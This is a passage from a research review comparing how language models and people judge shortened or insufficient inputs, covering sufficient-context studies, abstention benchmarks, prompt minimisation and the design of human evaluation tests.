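On ImageNet, where they kept 10% of the pixels, the choice of pixels mattered much less. After retraining, the network Inception v3 scored 71.4% with chosen pixels and 64.5% with random ones. When the right class only had to be among its five best guesses, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. This would be expected if the chosen pixels mainly convey a single prediction, because they then offer few clues to the right class when that prediction is wrong. The researchers call the ImageNet subsets indiscernible to humans, but their human test covered only CIFAR-10. People might recognise quite a lot from 10% of an ImageNet picture, which is almost 9,000 pixels.

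Training on random subsets does not fully solve the problem either. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that an explanation encodes when its choice of inputs helps to predict the label beyond what the visible values reveal. They prove that neither EVAL-X nor retraining tests such as FRESH reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it.

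An invented example shows how a selection can pass such tests. Suppose that most favourable reviews in a collection contain "wonderful" but not "dull", and most hostile ones the reverse. A few reviews contain both words, and only their last sentence reveals the critic's verdict. For these reviews, a program uses the last sentence to choose the label, then extracts "wonderful" if the review is favourable and "dull" if it is hostile. A classifier trained on random extracts from the whole collection would probably label these extracts correctly, because it would have learned which label each word usually goes with. A person would probably label them correctly too. Human-judged support would therefore be high, although neither word settles the label of a review that contains both.

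Puli and colleagues developed another test, STRIPE-X, that does rank the two kinds of explanation correctly. They used it on a large language model's explanations for the sentiment of film reviews and found encoding there too. The final version of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* reports that this happened even though the prompt asked the model to avoid it.

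## Large language models given shortened or insufficient text

A large language model can reply that a text does not contain the answer. If it keeps its answer after the evidence is removed, it may be relying on memory. In studies from 2024 to 2026, models often answered when the text was insufficient, and many of those answers were correct. People judged whether the text was sufficient in only some of these studies, while the others used a fixed rule or another language model. The studies that shortened prompts to save space did not ask people whether the shortened prompts still made sense.

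### What counts as sufficient context

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages and put them in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When such a system gives a wrong answer, either the model misread the passages or the passages did not contain the answer. To separate the two, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined a property of the question Q and its context C:

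(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born, even if it is false. A passage that gives the wrong year for a film's release is still sufficient for the question of when the film came out. A system can use the definition on new questions because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

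The definition does not mention the model's answer either. If the passage gives the year as 1994 and the model's answer is 1996, the context is still sufficient, although it does not support that answer. Crowd workers in the earlier studies judged whether a text supported a particular label. Sufficient context is a weaker requirement because the text can support any answer.

In other ways the standard is strict. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, although most readers would answer "France". The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

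Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, without using the correct answers or any model's responses. They made the task hard by including contexts that were closely related to the question but did not answer it. They then tested automatic raters against these labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the labels when its prompt included one worked example and 87.0% when it did not. A program that only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched 80.9%.

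The published precision and recall imply that 62 of the 115 contexts were sufficient, and that Gemini misclassified four sufficient contexts as insufficient and four insufficient ones as sufficient. The margin of error for its 93% accuracy is about 5 points.

### Correct answers from insufficient text

The researchers used the Gemini rater to sort questions from three datasets by whether the context was sufficient, then examined how several models had answered them. When the context was insufficient, the stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly, and either answered the rest wrongly or abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but got fewer right. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in the main comparison, gave the most wrong answers on two of the three datasets. Smaller models also often erred or abstained when the context was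 sufficient, whereas the larger ones usually answered those questions well.

Adding passages made all three of the larger models less likely to abstain.

| Model | Abstained without passages (%) | Abstained with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |

Joren and colleagues suspect that being given any text makes a model more confident. But these figures combine questions with sufficient and insufficient contexts. A model should abstain less when it has a passage that answers the question, so only part of the fall in abstentions can be a fault.

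A model can answer correctly from insufficient text in several ways. Some questions are easy to guess, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. For others, the context gives part of the answer and the model fills in the rest from memory. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their other roles, so the model has to know those already. Sometimes the model already knows the whole answer without the text.

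Answering from memory is not a fault in itself. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that answers if the context is enough "when combined with the model's parametric knowledge", meaning what it learned in training. A person who knew the actress's roles would answer too. Relying on memory becomes a problem if the user asked for an answer based only on the text, or assumes the answer came from the passages on the screen. It is also a problem in experiments, because a correct answer no longer shows that the text contained the information.

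Memory can account for a large share of such answers. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) asked GPT-4o the questions from several datasets without giving it any text, and removed those it got right. This left 2,291 of 7,405 questions in HotpotQA and 1,489 of 2,417 in MuSiQue, two datasets that Joren and colleagues had used. Joren and colleagues also set aside the questions that a model could answer without passages, and still found many correct answers from insufficient contexts, so complete answers held in memory don't explain all of them.

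Some of the rest may be rater errors. In the portion of MuSiQue that Joren and colleagues used, every question is supposed to be answerable from its 20 passages, yet the rater labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. The researchers had cut the contexts to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but raising the limit to 10,000 made practically no difference. When Jain and Garimella ran the same kind of rater with GPT-4o on eleven test sets, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It was only 65% on a set that combined the answerable part of MuSiQue with insufficient versions, made by removing the passages marked as necessary. If Gemini had similar trouble, some of the correct answers from "insufficient" text came from text that was in fact sufficient. The 93% agreement was measured on 115 examples from other datasets, so it doesn't rule this out.

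A model's judgement of the same text can also change between runs. One question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and according to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. A model rated this sufficient in one run but insufficient in another, on the grounds that the figure covers all the band's earnings and not just the tour. The dataset's label is "sufficient", but "insufficient" is a reasonable rating, and people would probably be divided as well.

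Models answer many of these questions correctly, so a system that abstained whenever the rater labelled the text "insufficient" would discard correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be correct. Compared with using the estimate alone, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2% to 10%, except for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the label did not help.

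### Questions that leave out what matters

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others have what the researchers call underspecified context, meaning that they could be answered if the context said more. The paper illustrates a missing detail that a model ought to notice with the question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which cannot be answered without the dog's weight.

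For mathematics and science, they made such questions from existing exam problems by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a shopkeeper's pencils might be reduced to "How many pencils are left?", which is so clearly unanswerable that it hardly needs testing on people. This deletion is much cruder than removing one phrase from a piece of evidence, as Atanasova and colleagues did for SufficientFacts, so a model that passes this test could still fail to notice when less information is missing.

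The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it says the model doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even if it also answers part of the question. Llama 3.1 8B classified the replies, and its labels matched those assigned by hand on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but every model's recall varied widely between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The Llama 3.1 models abstained about equally well at all sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

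Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with ordinary versions of the models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing details. Sometimes the written reasoning included uncertainty that the final answer did not reflect. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

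The researchers found a similar effect in another model family, Tülu 3, where the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered recall. This is probably because the questions in this kind of training always have an answer, so a model never earns the reward by declining to answer. Feng and colleagues criticized maximum likelihood training on much the same grounds in 2018.

### Telling the model to stay within the text

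Models may also abstain rarely because they weren't told to rely on the text alone. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study that measured the effect of a single sentence of instruction.

Each test question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. Mohammadi wrote the material and decided which parts it covered, so the judgement of support was human, but only one person's. Some gaps were tempting to fill. For example, one version of the material said that migrants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as they do, but not what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for everyone.

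In November 2026, Mohammadi ran 30 such cases five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, first with a prompt that only supplied the material and then with an added instruction to answer from it alone and say what it did not cover. The table shows how often the models made a claim about a part the material left out. Two Claude models, one of them Haiku 4.5, judged the same answers, and the table gives both sets of verdicts because the numbers depend on the judge.

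| Model and prompt | Haiku 4.5 as judge (%) | Sonnet 5.5 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, material only | 71 | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to stay within it | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, material only | 90 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to stay within it | 6 | 9 |

Under the first prompt, the models mostly declined to answer what the material did not cover, as an adviser who knew the subject would. They could identify the gaps, at least when each one was a separate part of the question. The instruction also caused Llama to decline 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

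The errors that remained were mostly overstatements. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with an unqualified "no". The text supports a weaker answer than that, and judges find it hard to decide how much it supports. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of these answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. Sonnet found an unsupported addition in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts, and Haiku in 2%.

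### Puzzles with one example deleted

An instruction to abstain had much less effect in a study where the sufficient and insufficient texts were more closely matched. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives a few example phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. The puzzles are meant to be solvable from the examples alone. Deleting one example gives a second version that is otherwise identical, so any change in a model's answers comes from the deletion or from chance.

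To choose the example, the researchers count how many questions depend on it:

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A word counts as needed for a question if it occurs in the question or its official answer. The researchers made a targeted version of each puzzle by deleting the example with the highest score, and another version by deleting a randomly chosen example. They call 46 of the 53 puzzles fragile because at least one example had a score above zero. In the other seven, every needed word occurred at least twice.

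The rule only approximates what a person could solve, as the researchers' own illustration shows. One example in a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, translates "samano tathāgato hoti" as "The philosopher is enlightened". No other example contains "hoti" ("is"), and two of the eight questions need it, so under the rule, deleting this example makes both unanswerable. But one of those questions asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle separately gives the words for "king", "village" and "god". A good solver could guess that this means "The king is the god of the village" and then use "hoti" to answer the other question. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on the puzzle both with and without the example, which corresponds to seven of the eight questions, so it must have got at least one of the two supposedly unanswerable questions right.

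Word endings cause the same difficulty. In Permyak, a language of Russia, a word that occurs only once may consist of a stem and suffixes that all appear in other examples. The researchers acknowledge that their rule counts some recoverable words as unrecoverable.

As a check, three language models received the original puzzle, its answers and the shortened version. Gemini 3 Flash judged 33 of the 46 fragile puzzles unsolvable after the targeted deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 28 and GPT-5.4 judged 23. Together, the models gave that verdict only once across the seven robust puzzles. The wording of the prompt weakens this check, because the models had to judge whether the original answer was still "valid" for the modified puzzle, and an answer can remain correct even if people can no longer work it out.

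No humans tried to solve the shortened puzzles. Majmudar and Filatova argue that finding experts in 52 languages would be impractical, and that experts could not separate what the examples show from what they already know. That is a good reason not to use experts, but the olympiad is for school pupils who don't know the languages. Pupils could have been asked to solve the shortened puzzles or say which questions had become impossible.

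The table gives results for models the researchers accessed in March 2026. The researchers told the models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" for any question that could not be solved. Scores are the average share of exactly correct answers, with an unanswered puzzle counted as zero.

| Model | Score, full puzzle | Random example deleted | Targeted example deleted | Puzzles left unanswered (full / random / targeted) |
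|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 13 / 15 / 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 3 / 2 / 4 |

Only Gemini's drop after the targeted deletion is statistically significant (p = 0.005). Small drops are expected because the deletion affects only a few of a puzzle's questions, and the average includes all of them.

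The number of unanswered puzzles hardly changed. Claude's abstentions seem unrelated to the missing example. After a random deletion, it left 10 puzzles unanswered that it had attempted when given the full version, but it also attempted 8 that it had previously left unanswered. After the targeted deletion, these numbers were 11 and 9. This looks more like instability than a response to missing evidence, especially as the unanswered count includes puzzles for which the model produced no output.

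The researchers also count abstentions only by whole puzzle. The right response to the Pali deletion would be to write "N/A" for at most two of the eight questions and answer the rest, but a model that did this would presumably not be counted as abstaining. The near-zero counts are therefore less direct evidence that models failed to notice the gap than they appear to be.

Majmudar and Filatova emphasise results on individual puzzles more. On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the full puzzle, and on seven of these it scored higher. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. But an unchanged score does not show that the model answered the damaged questions correctly. Gemini scored zero on both versions of one of the 21 puzzles, and on others it may have got different questions right in each version, since every model tried each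 version only once.

A perfect score is better evidence because it requires correct answers to the damaged questions. After the targeted deletion, Gemini scored 1.00 on the Estonian, Swedish and Welsh puzzles. All three are living languages with plenty of text online, so Gemini had probably learned them in training. It may also have memorised the published puzzles. When the researchers removed every example, the models still scored between 0.15 and 0.27.

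A Swedish speaker would also solve the Swedish puzzle without the missing example, even if told not to use outside knowledge. The score does not distinguish a model that ignored this instruction from one that inferred the answer from the remaining text. Newly written puzzles in invented languages would rule out prior knowledge of the language, and testing human solvers would help measure how often the answer can be inferred from what remains.

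### Prompts cut down to what the model needs

The studies of abstention remove information and test whether the model detects the loss. Research on prompt minimisation instead removes as much of the prompt as possible without changing the output, much as input reduction did in 2018, usually to save money and time.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a few-shot prompt, which teaches a task by showing worked examples. The task was to break a request for a computer program into numbered conditions and join them in a logical formula. They used delta debugging, a method that programmers developed for finding the smallest input that still triggers a bug:

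1. Split the prompt into two pieces and test whether either piece alone gives the same output as before. If one does, keep it and start again.
2. Otherwise, test whether the prompt still works without one of the pieces. If it does, delete that piece.
3. If nothing can go, split the text into smaller pieces and repeat.

The method needs no importance scores. The researchers counted a deletion as successful only if the model produced the same formulas as before for two test requests, and did so again when they repeated the run.

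On average, the models did not need 65.3% of the prompt's characters. This share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, which kept only 223 of 1,749 characters. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" were kept most often, while explanations of how one example related to the next were mostly removed. These figures cover six models at two settings but only one prompt, so they show how much models differ but give little indication of how much of other prompts is redundant.

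Nobody asked people to read the shortened prompts. They would need a different question from the one in the 2018 experiment, because the two test requests stayed whole while the instructions and examples around them shrank. A reader would still have all the facts but might not know what to do with them. The surviving labels and formulas might make the task clear enough for a programmer, or only the model that kept them may be able to use them.

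Shortened prompts sometimes work on models other than the one that produced them. With randomness in the output switched off, the researchers tried each prompt on the other five models, for 30 combinations in total. In 22 of them the output had the right form, and its average accuracy was 78%. If the eight failures count as zero, the average is about 57%. The prompt Qwen 2.5 32B produced at this setting worked on none of the other models. Prompts that remained longer after shortening generally transferred better. Some of the shortest prompts evidently relied on quirks of one model, but success on a second model would not prove that a person could follow them.

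In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite prompts in fewer words instead of deleting parts. They started with 60 open-ended prompts, which were written by language models and averaged 128 words. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B shortened them to an average of 4% to 25% of their original length, depending on the method. The researchers used BERTScore to compare the outputs from the original and shortened prompts. BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning and gives about 1 for identical texts. The average scores were 0.88 to 0.90, which they take as a sign that the outputs stayed close.

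One of their examples suggests otherwise. The original prompt is a request for an accessible explanation of photosynthesis for 10th-grade students that covers, among other things, the role of stomata and the effects of deforestation. Llama's shortest version, "Photosynthesis in 5 steps", omits the audience, the stomata and the deforestation, and specifies a number of steps, which the original did not. Its output still scored 0.89. Any explanation of photosynthesis will mention light, water and sugar, because the model supplies them from memory, and that alone makes two outputs similar.

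Readers would need the score for outputs to two unrelated prompts to interpret the 0.89, but Juston and colleagues do not report it. They used no human judges and name human preference studies as a next step. A person comparing the two photosynthesis prompts would surely say that the short one is no longer the same request.

### Removing words by type

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words in fixed stages, regardless of how the model responded. A program labelled each word's part of speech and kept fewer parts of speech at each stage. The table shows the stages applied to an invented problem, along with accuracy on GSM8K and BoolQ. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. The researchers call one model GPT-5.4, but the version they list is a GPT-5 release from August 2025.

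| Words kept | Invented example | "GPT-5.4", GSM8K (%) | GPT-4o, GSM8K (%) | GPT-4o, BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Tom has 3 boxes with 12 pencils in each and loses 5. How many pencils are left? | 90.8 | 89.8 | 81.5 |
| All except articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words | Tom has 3 boxes 12 pencils loses 5. How many pencils are left? | 82.8 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | Tom has 3 boxes 12 pencils loses 5 pencils are left | 41.5 | 22.1 | 35.7 |
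| Nouns and numbers | Tom 3 boxes 12 pencils 5 pencils | 18.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| The first 15 of those | (the same) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the invented problem, the first stage removes "in each", so a person can no longer tell whether Tom started with 36 pencils or 12, and a model could not be faulted for a wrong answer. On BoolQ, where the passages contain more repetition, GPT-4o kept 91% of its accuracy at the same stage. In tests by Sugawara and colleagues, BERT-large kept a similar share when only content words were left, and people judged nearly all of those questions solvable. Adeyemi and colleagues did not show the filtered questions to people, so it is unclear from their figures whether a model failed at a problem that a reader could still solve or one that had become impossible.

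The scores also fell for reasons other than the missing words. The researchers lowered the limit on reply length at each stage, from 400 tokens with the full question to 20 at the last stage, which is too short for most arithmetic. The wording of the instructions also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 36.2% on complete GSM8K problems with the neutral prompt used for the filtered questions, but 97.1% when told to reason step by step and mark its final answer.

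The BoolQ scores are the strangest, since guessing would give about 50%. Given only nouns and numbers, GPT-4o scored 5.7%, even though it had up to 150 tokens for its reply, so it can't have been choosing between "yes" and "no" on most of these questions. It may have commented on the list of words or asked what the question was, as a person given the same list probably would. The scoring program checked for a "yes" or a "no", so it would have counted a request for the missing question as an error.

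## Why models and people disagree: the cases compared

The studies that showed shortened inputs to people differ in so many ways that their mismatch rates can't be compared directly. The table lists the differences that matter most for explaining a mismatch.

| Study | What chose the removals | What people had to do | "Cannot tell" allowed? | Control | Had the model trained on short inputs? | Direction of the mismatch |
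|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The model's importance scores | Do the task, or pick the better of two fragments | No | Random words, only when picking between fragments | No | Model keeps its label, people mostly can't give it |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Fixed language rules | Say whether the text gives a rationale for an answer | Yes | None | Only on tagged text | Small gaps both ways, one large gap in the model's favour |
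| Jain and colleagues | Another model's importance scores | Pick one of two labels | No, but they could mark a guess | Random extracts and annotators' rationales | Yes | Little mismatch |
| Shen and colleagues | A network trained to select words | Guess a review's sentiment | No | Random words | Yes | Model right, people often wrong on the shortest extracts |
| Carter and colleagues | The network's own confidence | Pick one of ten classes | No | Random pixels, shown only to networks | Not at first | Network right, people mostly wrong |
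| Atanasova and colleagues | Grammar software | Say whether the evidence is still enough | Yes | None | Not on shortened evidence | Models give verdicts where people see a gap, rarely the reverse |
| Joren and colleagues | Nobody (the passages came as they were) | Say whether the text allows a plausible answer | Yes | None | Unknown | Models answer, often correctly, from insufficient text |

In the last row, people labelled only 115 texts, and Gemini judged the rest.

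In most of the mismatches, the model gives an answer that people can't justify from the same text. The gap is small for Jain and colleagues' classifier, which had trained on extracts, as one would expect if unfamiliar inputs cause the mismatches. But those extracts had roughly 60 to 200 words, while Feng and colleagues' reduced questions had about two, so length could explain the difference just as well. No two rows in the table differ in only one column, so finding the cause takes further experiments on the same inputs.

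People can also see support where a model does not. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) notes that a sufficient rationale can fail an automatic test because the model never learned the rule that connects it to the label. Its example depends on how "sits" relates to "laying". If a stronger model keeps the label when given only the rationale, the first model probably lacked the knowledge.

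### Tests that separate the causes

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs | Train a new model on reduced inputs, then test it on new ones | It can't predict the labels | Carter and colleagues (it could) |
| A real pattern in the dataset | The same | It predicts them well | Carter and colleagues; Poliak and colleagues, with whole hypotheses |
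| Remembered facts | Delete the fact from the text, and separately change it | The answer survives the deletion but not the change | Joren and colleagues, only without any text |
| A default label | Give the model an empty input | It gives the same label | Longpre and colleagues; Sugawara and colleagues |
| Limits on the human side | Let people abstain, and let them learn from labelled fragments | The gap narrows | Several allowed abstention, nobody tried the learning |

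Several causes can act on the same input, and most of these tests have a catch.

Feng and colleagues trained models to give low-confidence predictions on fragments, and input reduction then left longer ones. This could mean that the original models were overconfident or that they relied on a pattern in the dataset, because the training penalises confidence whether or not a real clue supports it. One way to tell these explanations apart is to test the retrained models on other data, where they should do worse if they have lost a useful clue.

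To see whether a similar penalty lowered performance on other data, Longpre and colleagues trained models with it on each of six question-answering datasets and tested each model on 12 evaluation sets from other sources. F1 fell by an average of 2.7 points (±1.1 at 95% confidence) on those sets, but by only 0.2 on the model's own dataset. The fragments therefore probably contained something useful, though for three of the six training sets the fall was within the margin of error. The penalty did make the fragments easier for people, whose F1 on SQuAD rose from 41.6 to 60.7, about the same gain as in 2018.

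Longpre and colleagues conclude that neither poor calibration, nor a lack of pretraining, nor the biases of a particular dataset explains how models behave on reduced inputs. Their case against poor calibration is weak. They relied on earlier findings that pretrained models are better calibrated, but BERT was usually more confident about the fragment than about the full question, so it was badly calibrated on reduced inputs.

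Their argument against dataset-specific patterns as the explanation is stronger. They took the fragments produced by a model trained on one dataset and gave them to a model trained on another. On average, these fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between random words and full questions. Patterns specific to one dataset would be unlikely to transfer this well. However, the answers in all the datasets are pieces of a passage, so the datasets may share patterns.

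Even if a model retrained on reduced inputs performs well, it may be relying on knowledge from pretraining. Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG, a multiple-choice test of what happens next, with the opening sentence removed. It still scored 74.9%, compared with 85.4% on the full text. BERT may have found a pattern in the answer options, but the researchers suspect that information leaked through pretraining, because the program that wrote the options had learned from the same collection of books. Repeating the test with a network that has not been pretrained would help to settle which explanation is right.

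A pattern in the data also doesn't prove that the original model uses it. Elazar and colleagues found that where a partial-input model beat the most common label by less than 10 points, models trained on both parts of the input nearly always changed their answer when one part changed (the lowest score was 78.7%). Where the partial-input model did much better, the results varied. On reading comprehension it was 32 to 71 points ahead, yet the models trained on both parts still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. A weak partial-input baseline is therefore fairly good evidence that a model doesn't rely on this kind of shortcut, but a strong baseline is only weak evidence that it does.

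Default labels are the easiest cause to test for, and they matter. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty one, at 40%, meaning that the model picked the same piece of the passage with no question at all. This also affects their human test, because a random control of the same length would be blank too. If their 100 test questions were typical, about 40 of the comparisons were between two blanks. The 15-point lead of BERT's fragments over random words would then come entirely from the other 60, where it would be about 25 points.

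A model's default label depends on which labels are available. SQuAD 2.0 lets a model reply that there is no answer. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted every question, BERT-large gave that reply each time, which is the right response to a blank question.

Showing that a model relied on a memorized fact takes two tests. Take the claim that Atlantic Records released *Unison*. Suppose the model switches from "refutes" to "supports" when the evidence is edited to name Atlantic, then returns to "refutes" when the company's name is deleted. The model may have memorized that the real company was Columbia, or it may tend to label claims worded like this one "refutes". Repeating the test with invented names would separate the two explanations. Sugawara and colleagues suggest fictional texts for this reason but did not try them.

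Joren and colleagues inferred causes mostly by reading the answers. They sorted the correct answers that models gave from insufficient text into eight types and believe memory explains most of them, but give no count for each type. Atanasova and colleagues suspected either memory or patterns in the claims, but could not separate the two.

Forcing annotators to choose a label hides which answers are guesses, and forbidding them to use outside knowledge can by itself make them disagree with a model. Atanasova and colleagues' annotators had to ignore what they already knew, while the models could use outside knowledge. A second group of annotators without this restriction would show how much it contributes to the disagreement. People may also need practice with unfamiliar formats, such as text in which a tag replaces every word.

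Weak cues are harder to deal with, because nobody can tell from one example that "cat" goes with contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person who learns the task from examples containing cues that give away the label. This person would have to learn the cues if the premises were removed, but might still learn to do the task properly if the premises were included. Nobody has run this experiment on reduced inputs. It would show whether people can't use the cues or just haven't had the chance to learn them.

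### One fragment: "dancing"

The SNLI fragment "dancing" is a good case for these tests. The premise has a man and a woman dancing in the street, yet BiMPM labelled the fragment a contradiction, the same label it gave the full hypothesis about two men.

Remembered facts are an unlikely cause, because the caption describes an unnamed couple and the only pretrained part of BiMPM was its word embeddings. Word overlap doesn't explain the prediction either, because a shared word should push the model towards entailment. The fall in confidence from 0.977 to 0.706 suggests that the deleted words, probably "Two man", affected the prediction, but it doesn't explain why confidence stayed that high.

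After uncertainty training, the model's reduction of this example stopped at "two man dancing". With three words left, the procedure tries deleting only the lowest-scoring word, so this shows only that the retrained model changed its label when that word was removed. The model might still label "dancing" a contradiction, so the training may not have fixed this example.

These tests would help to decide:

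1. Give BiMPM the premise with an empty hypothesis. If it answers "contradiction" with about 0.7 confidence, that is its default and "dancing" adds nothing.
2. Pair "dancing" with other premises, such as a couple asleep or two men dancing. If the label never changes, the model is ignoring the premise.
3. Count the labels of all training hypotheses that contain "dancing", then train a new model on randomly shortened hypotheses, with and without their premises. If these favour "contradiction", the dataset contains a pattern. Random shortening matters because BiMPM's own choice of words could give away its prediction.
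4. Train BiMPM again from several random starts. If the label for "dancing" varies from run to run, the model was probably just sure of itself where it had no data.
5. Give "dancing" to the model after uncertainty training. A large fall in confidence would show that the training reached this fragment, but it would fit overconfidence and a learned pattern equally well.
6. Ask people to choose between the three labels and "cannot tell", and to say how sure they are. Confident answers of "entailment" would mean that the fragment supports a different label. "Cannot tell" would mean that it supports none.

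Feng and colleagues report none of these results for this example. The second model's agreement with BiMPM suggests that the two models share patterns in general, but the researchers don't say whether "dancing" was among the fragments it was given.

Longpre and colleagues have a result related to the fourth test. On SQuAD, models trained from different random starts left similar fragments. The average word overlap was 57%, compared with 14% for random words, so the fragments were not pure noise. Carter and colleagues found the opposite with images, where a second copy of the same network could rarely classify the pixels that the first had chosen.

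### How the choice of examples affects the mismatch rate

Most of these researchers chose their examples partly by how the model had behaved. Feng and colleagues used only examples that the model had classified correctly, and showed people only shortened versions for which its prediction stayed the same.

When a study keeps only correct predictions, the correct label and the predicted label are the same, so one human answer can be checked against both. But the results then don't cover the model's errors, which are often what people want explained. For their human test, Carter and colleagues used only images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They also found that networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they misclassified than on images they got right. If the same holds for text, a human test that included errors might find an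 even larger mismatch between models and people.

On SNLI, examples with a give-away pattern are at most slightly overrepresented among correct predictions. Srikanth and Rudinger's hypothesis-only model was right on 70% of the test set and their full model on 91%, so the hypothesis-only model must have been right on between 67% and 77% of the examples that the full model got right.

Requiring the reduced input to keep the original prediction has a larger effect. Suppose a model assigned one of three labels at random to each one-word hypothesis. If a search tried every word of a seven-word hypothesis, the chance that at least one would keep the original label is 1 − (2/3)^7, or 94%. Input reduction searches less widely, and the agreement with a second model shows that not all of its fragments kept the label by chance. But the existence of a fragment that keeps the label is, by itself, weak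 evidence for any conclusion.

Feng and colleagues showed people only fragments on which the model kept its label. They could therefore measure how often people fail on such fragments, but not how often the model keeps its label on fragments that people find useless. Measuring both requires fragments chosen without regard to the model's response, such as those left by random deletions of a fixed length.

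Sugawara and colleagues came close to this. They required the model to answer correctly on the full text, whether or not it did so on the altered text, so they could also find questions that only people could solve after the alteration. Jain and colleagues took 100 random documents from each test set.

Elazar and colleagues had to leave out examples where the model had already predicted the default label, because changing part of the input should not change that prediction. Their test therefore does not cover cases where a model predicts "neutral" without using the premise. The remaining examples differ between models, so the researchers also compared the models on examples where all of them had made the same prediction, and found similar trends.

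### Designing the human test

A useful human test needs one control that people should pass and another that they should fail. Jain and colleagues used annotators' rationales as the first and random extracts as the second. If people do well with the annotators' rationales, the task and instructions are evidently clear enough, so poor results on other extracts are more likely to come from the extracts themselves. An empty input would help as a third control, because it measures how people answer when they have no text to judge.

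The order in which people see the images also matters. Carter and colleagues showed the same four people 5%, then 30%, then 50% of each image. The 5% result is unaffected because nobody had seen the images before, but the earlier views may have raised the later scores. Using a separate group for each percentage avoids this problem but requires more participants.

Researchers should report disagreement between readers rather than remove it by majority vote. If two of three people call "dancing" an entailment and the third calls it neutral, the majority label hides doubt about what the fragment means. Agreement can also mislead. Jain and colleagues report average agreement of over 89% on MultiRC, but the majority was right on only 57% to 69% of the extracts chosen by models or at random. If that average covers those extracts, people often agreed on the wrong answer.

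The number of examples depends on the size of the gap that researchers hope to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True accuracy in the two groups | Independent judgements needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
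| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |

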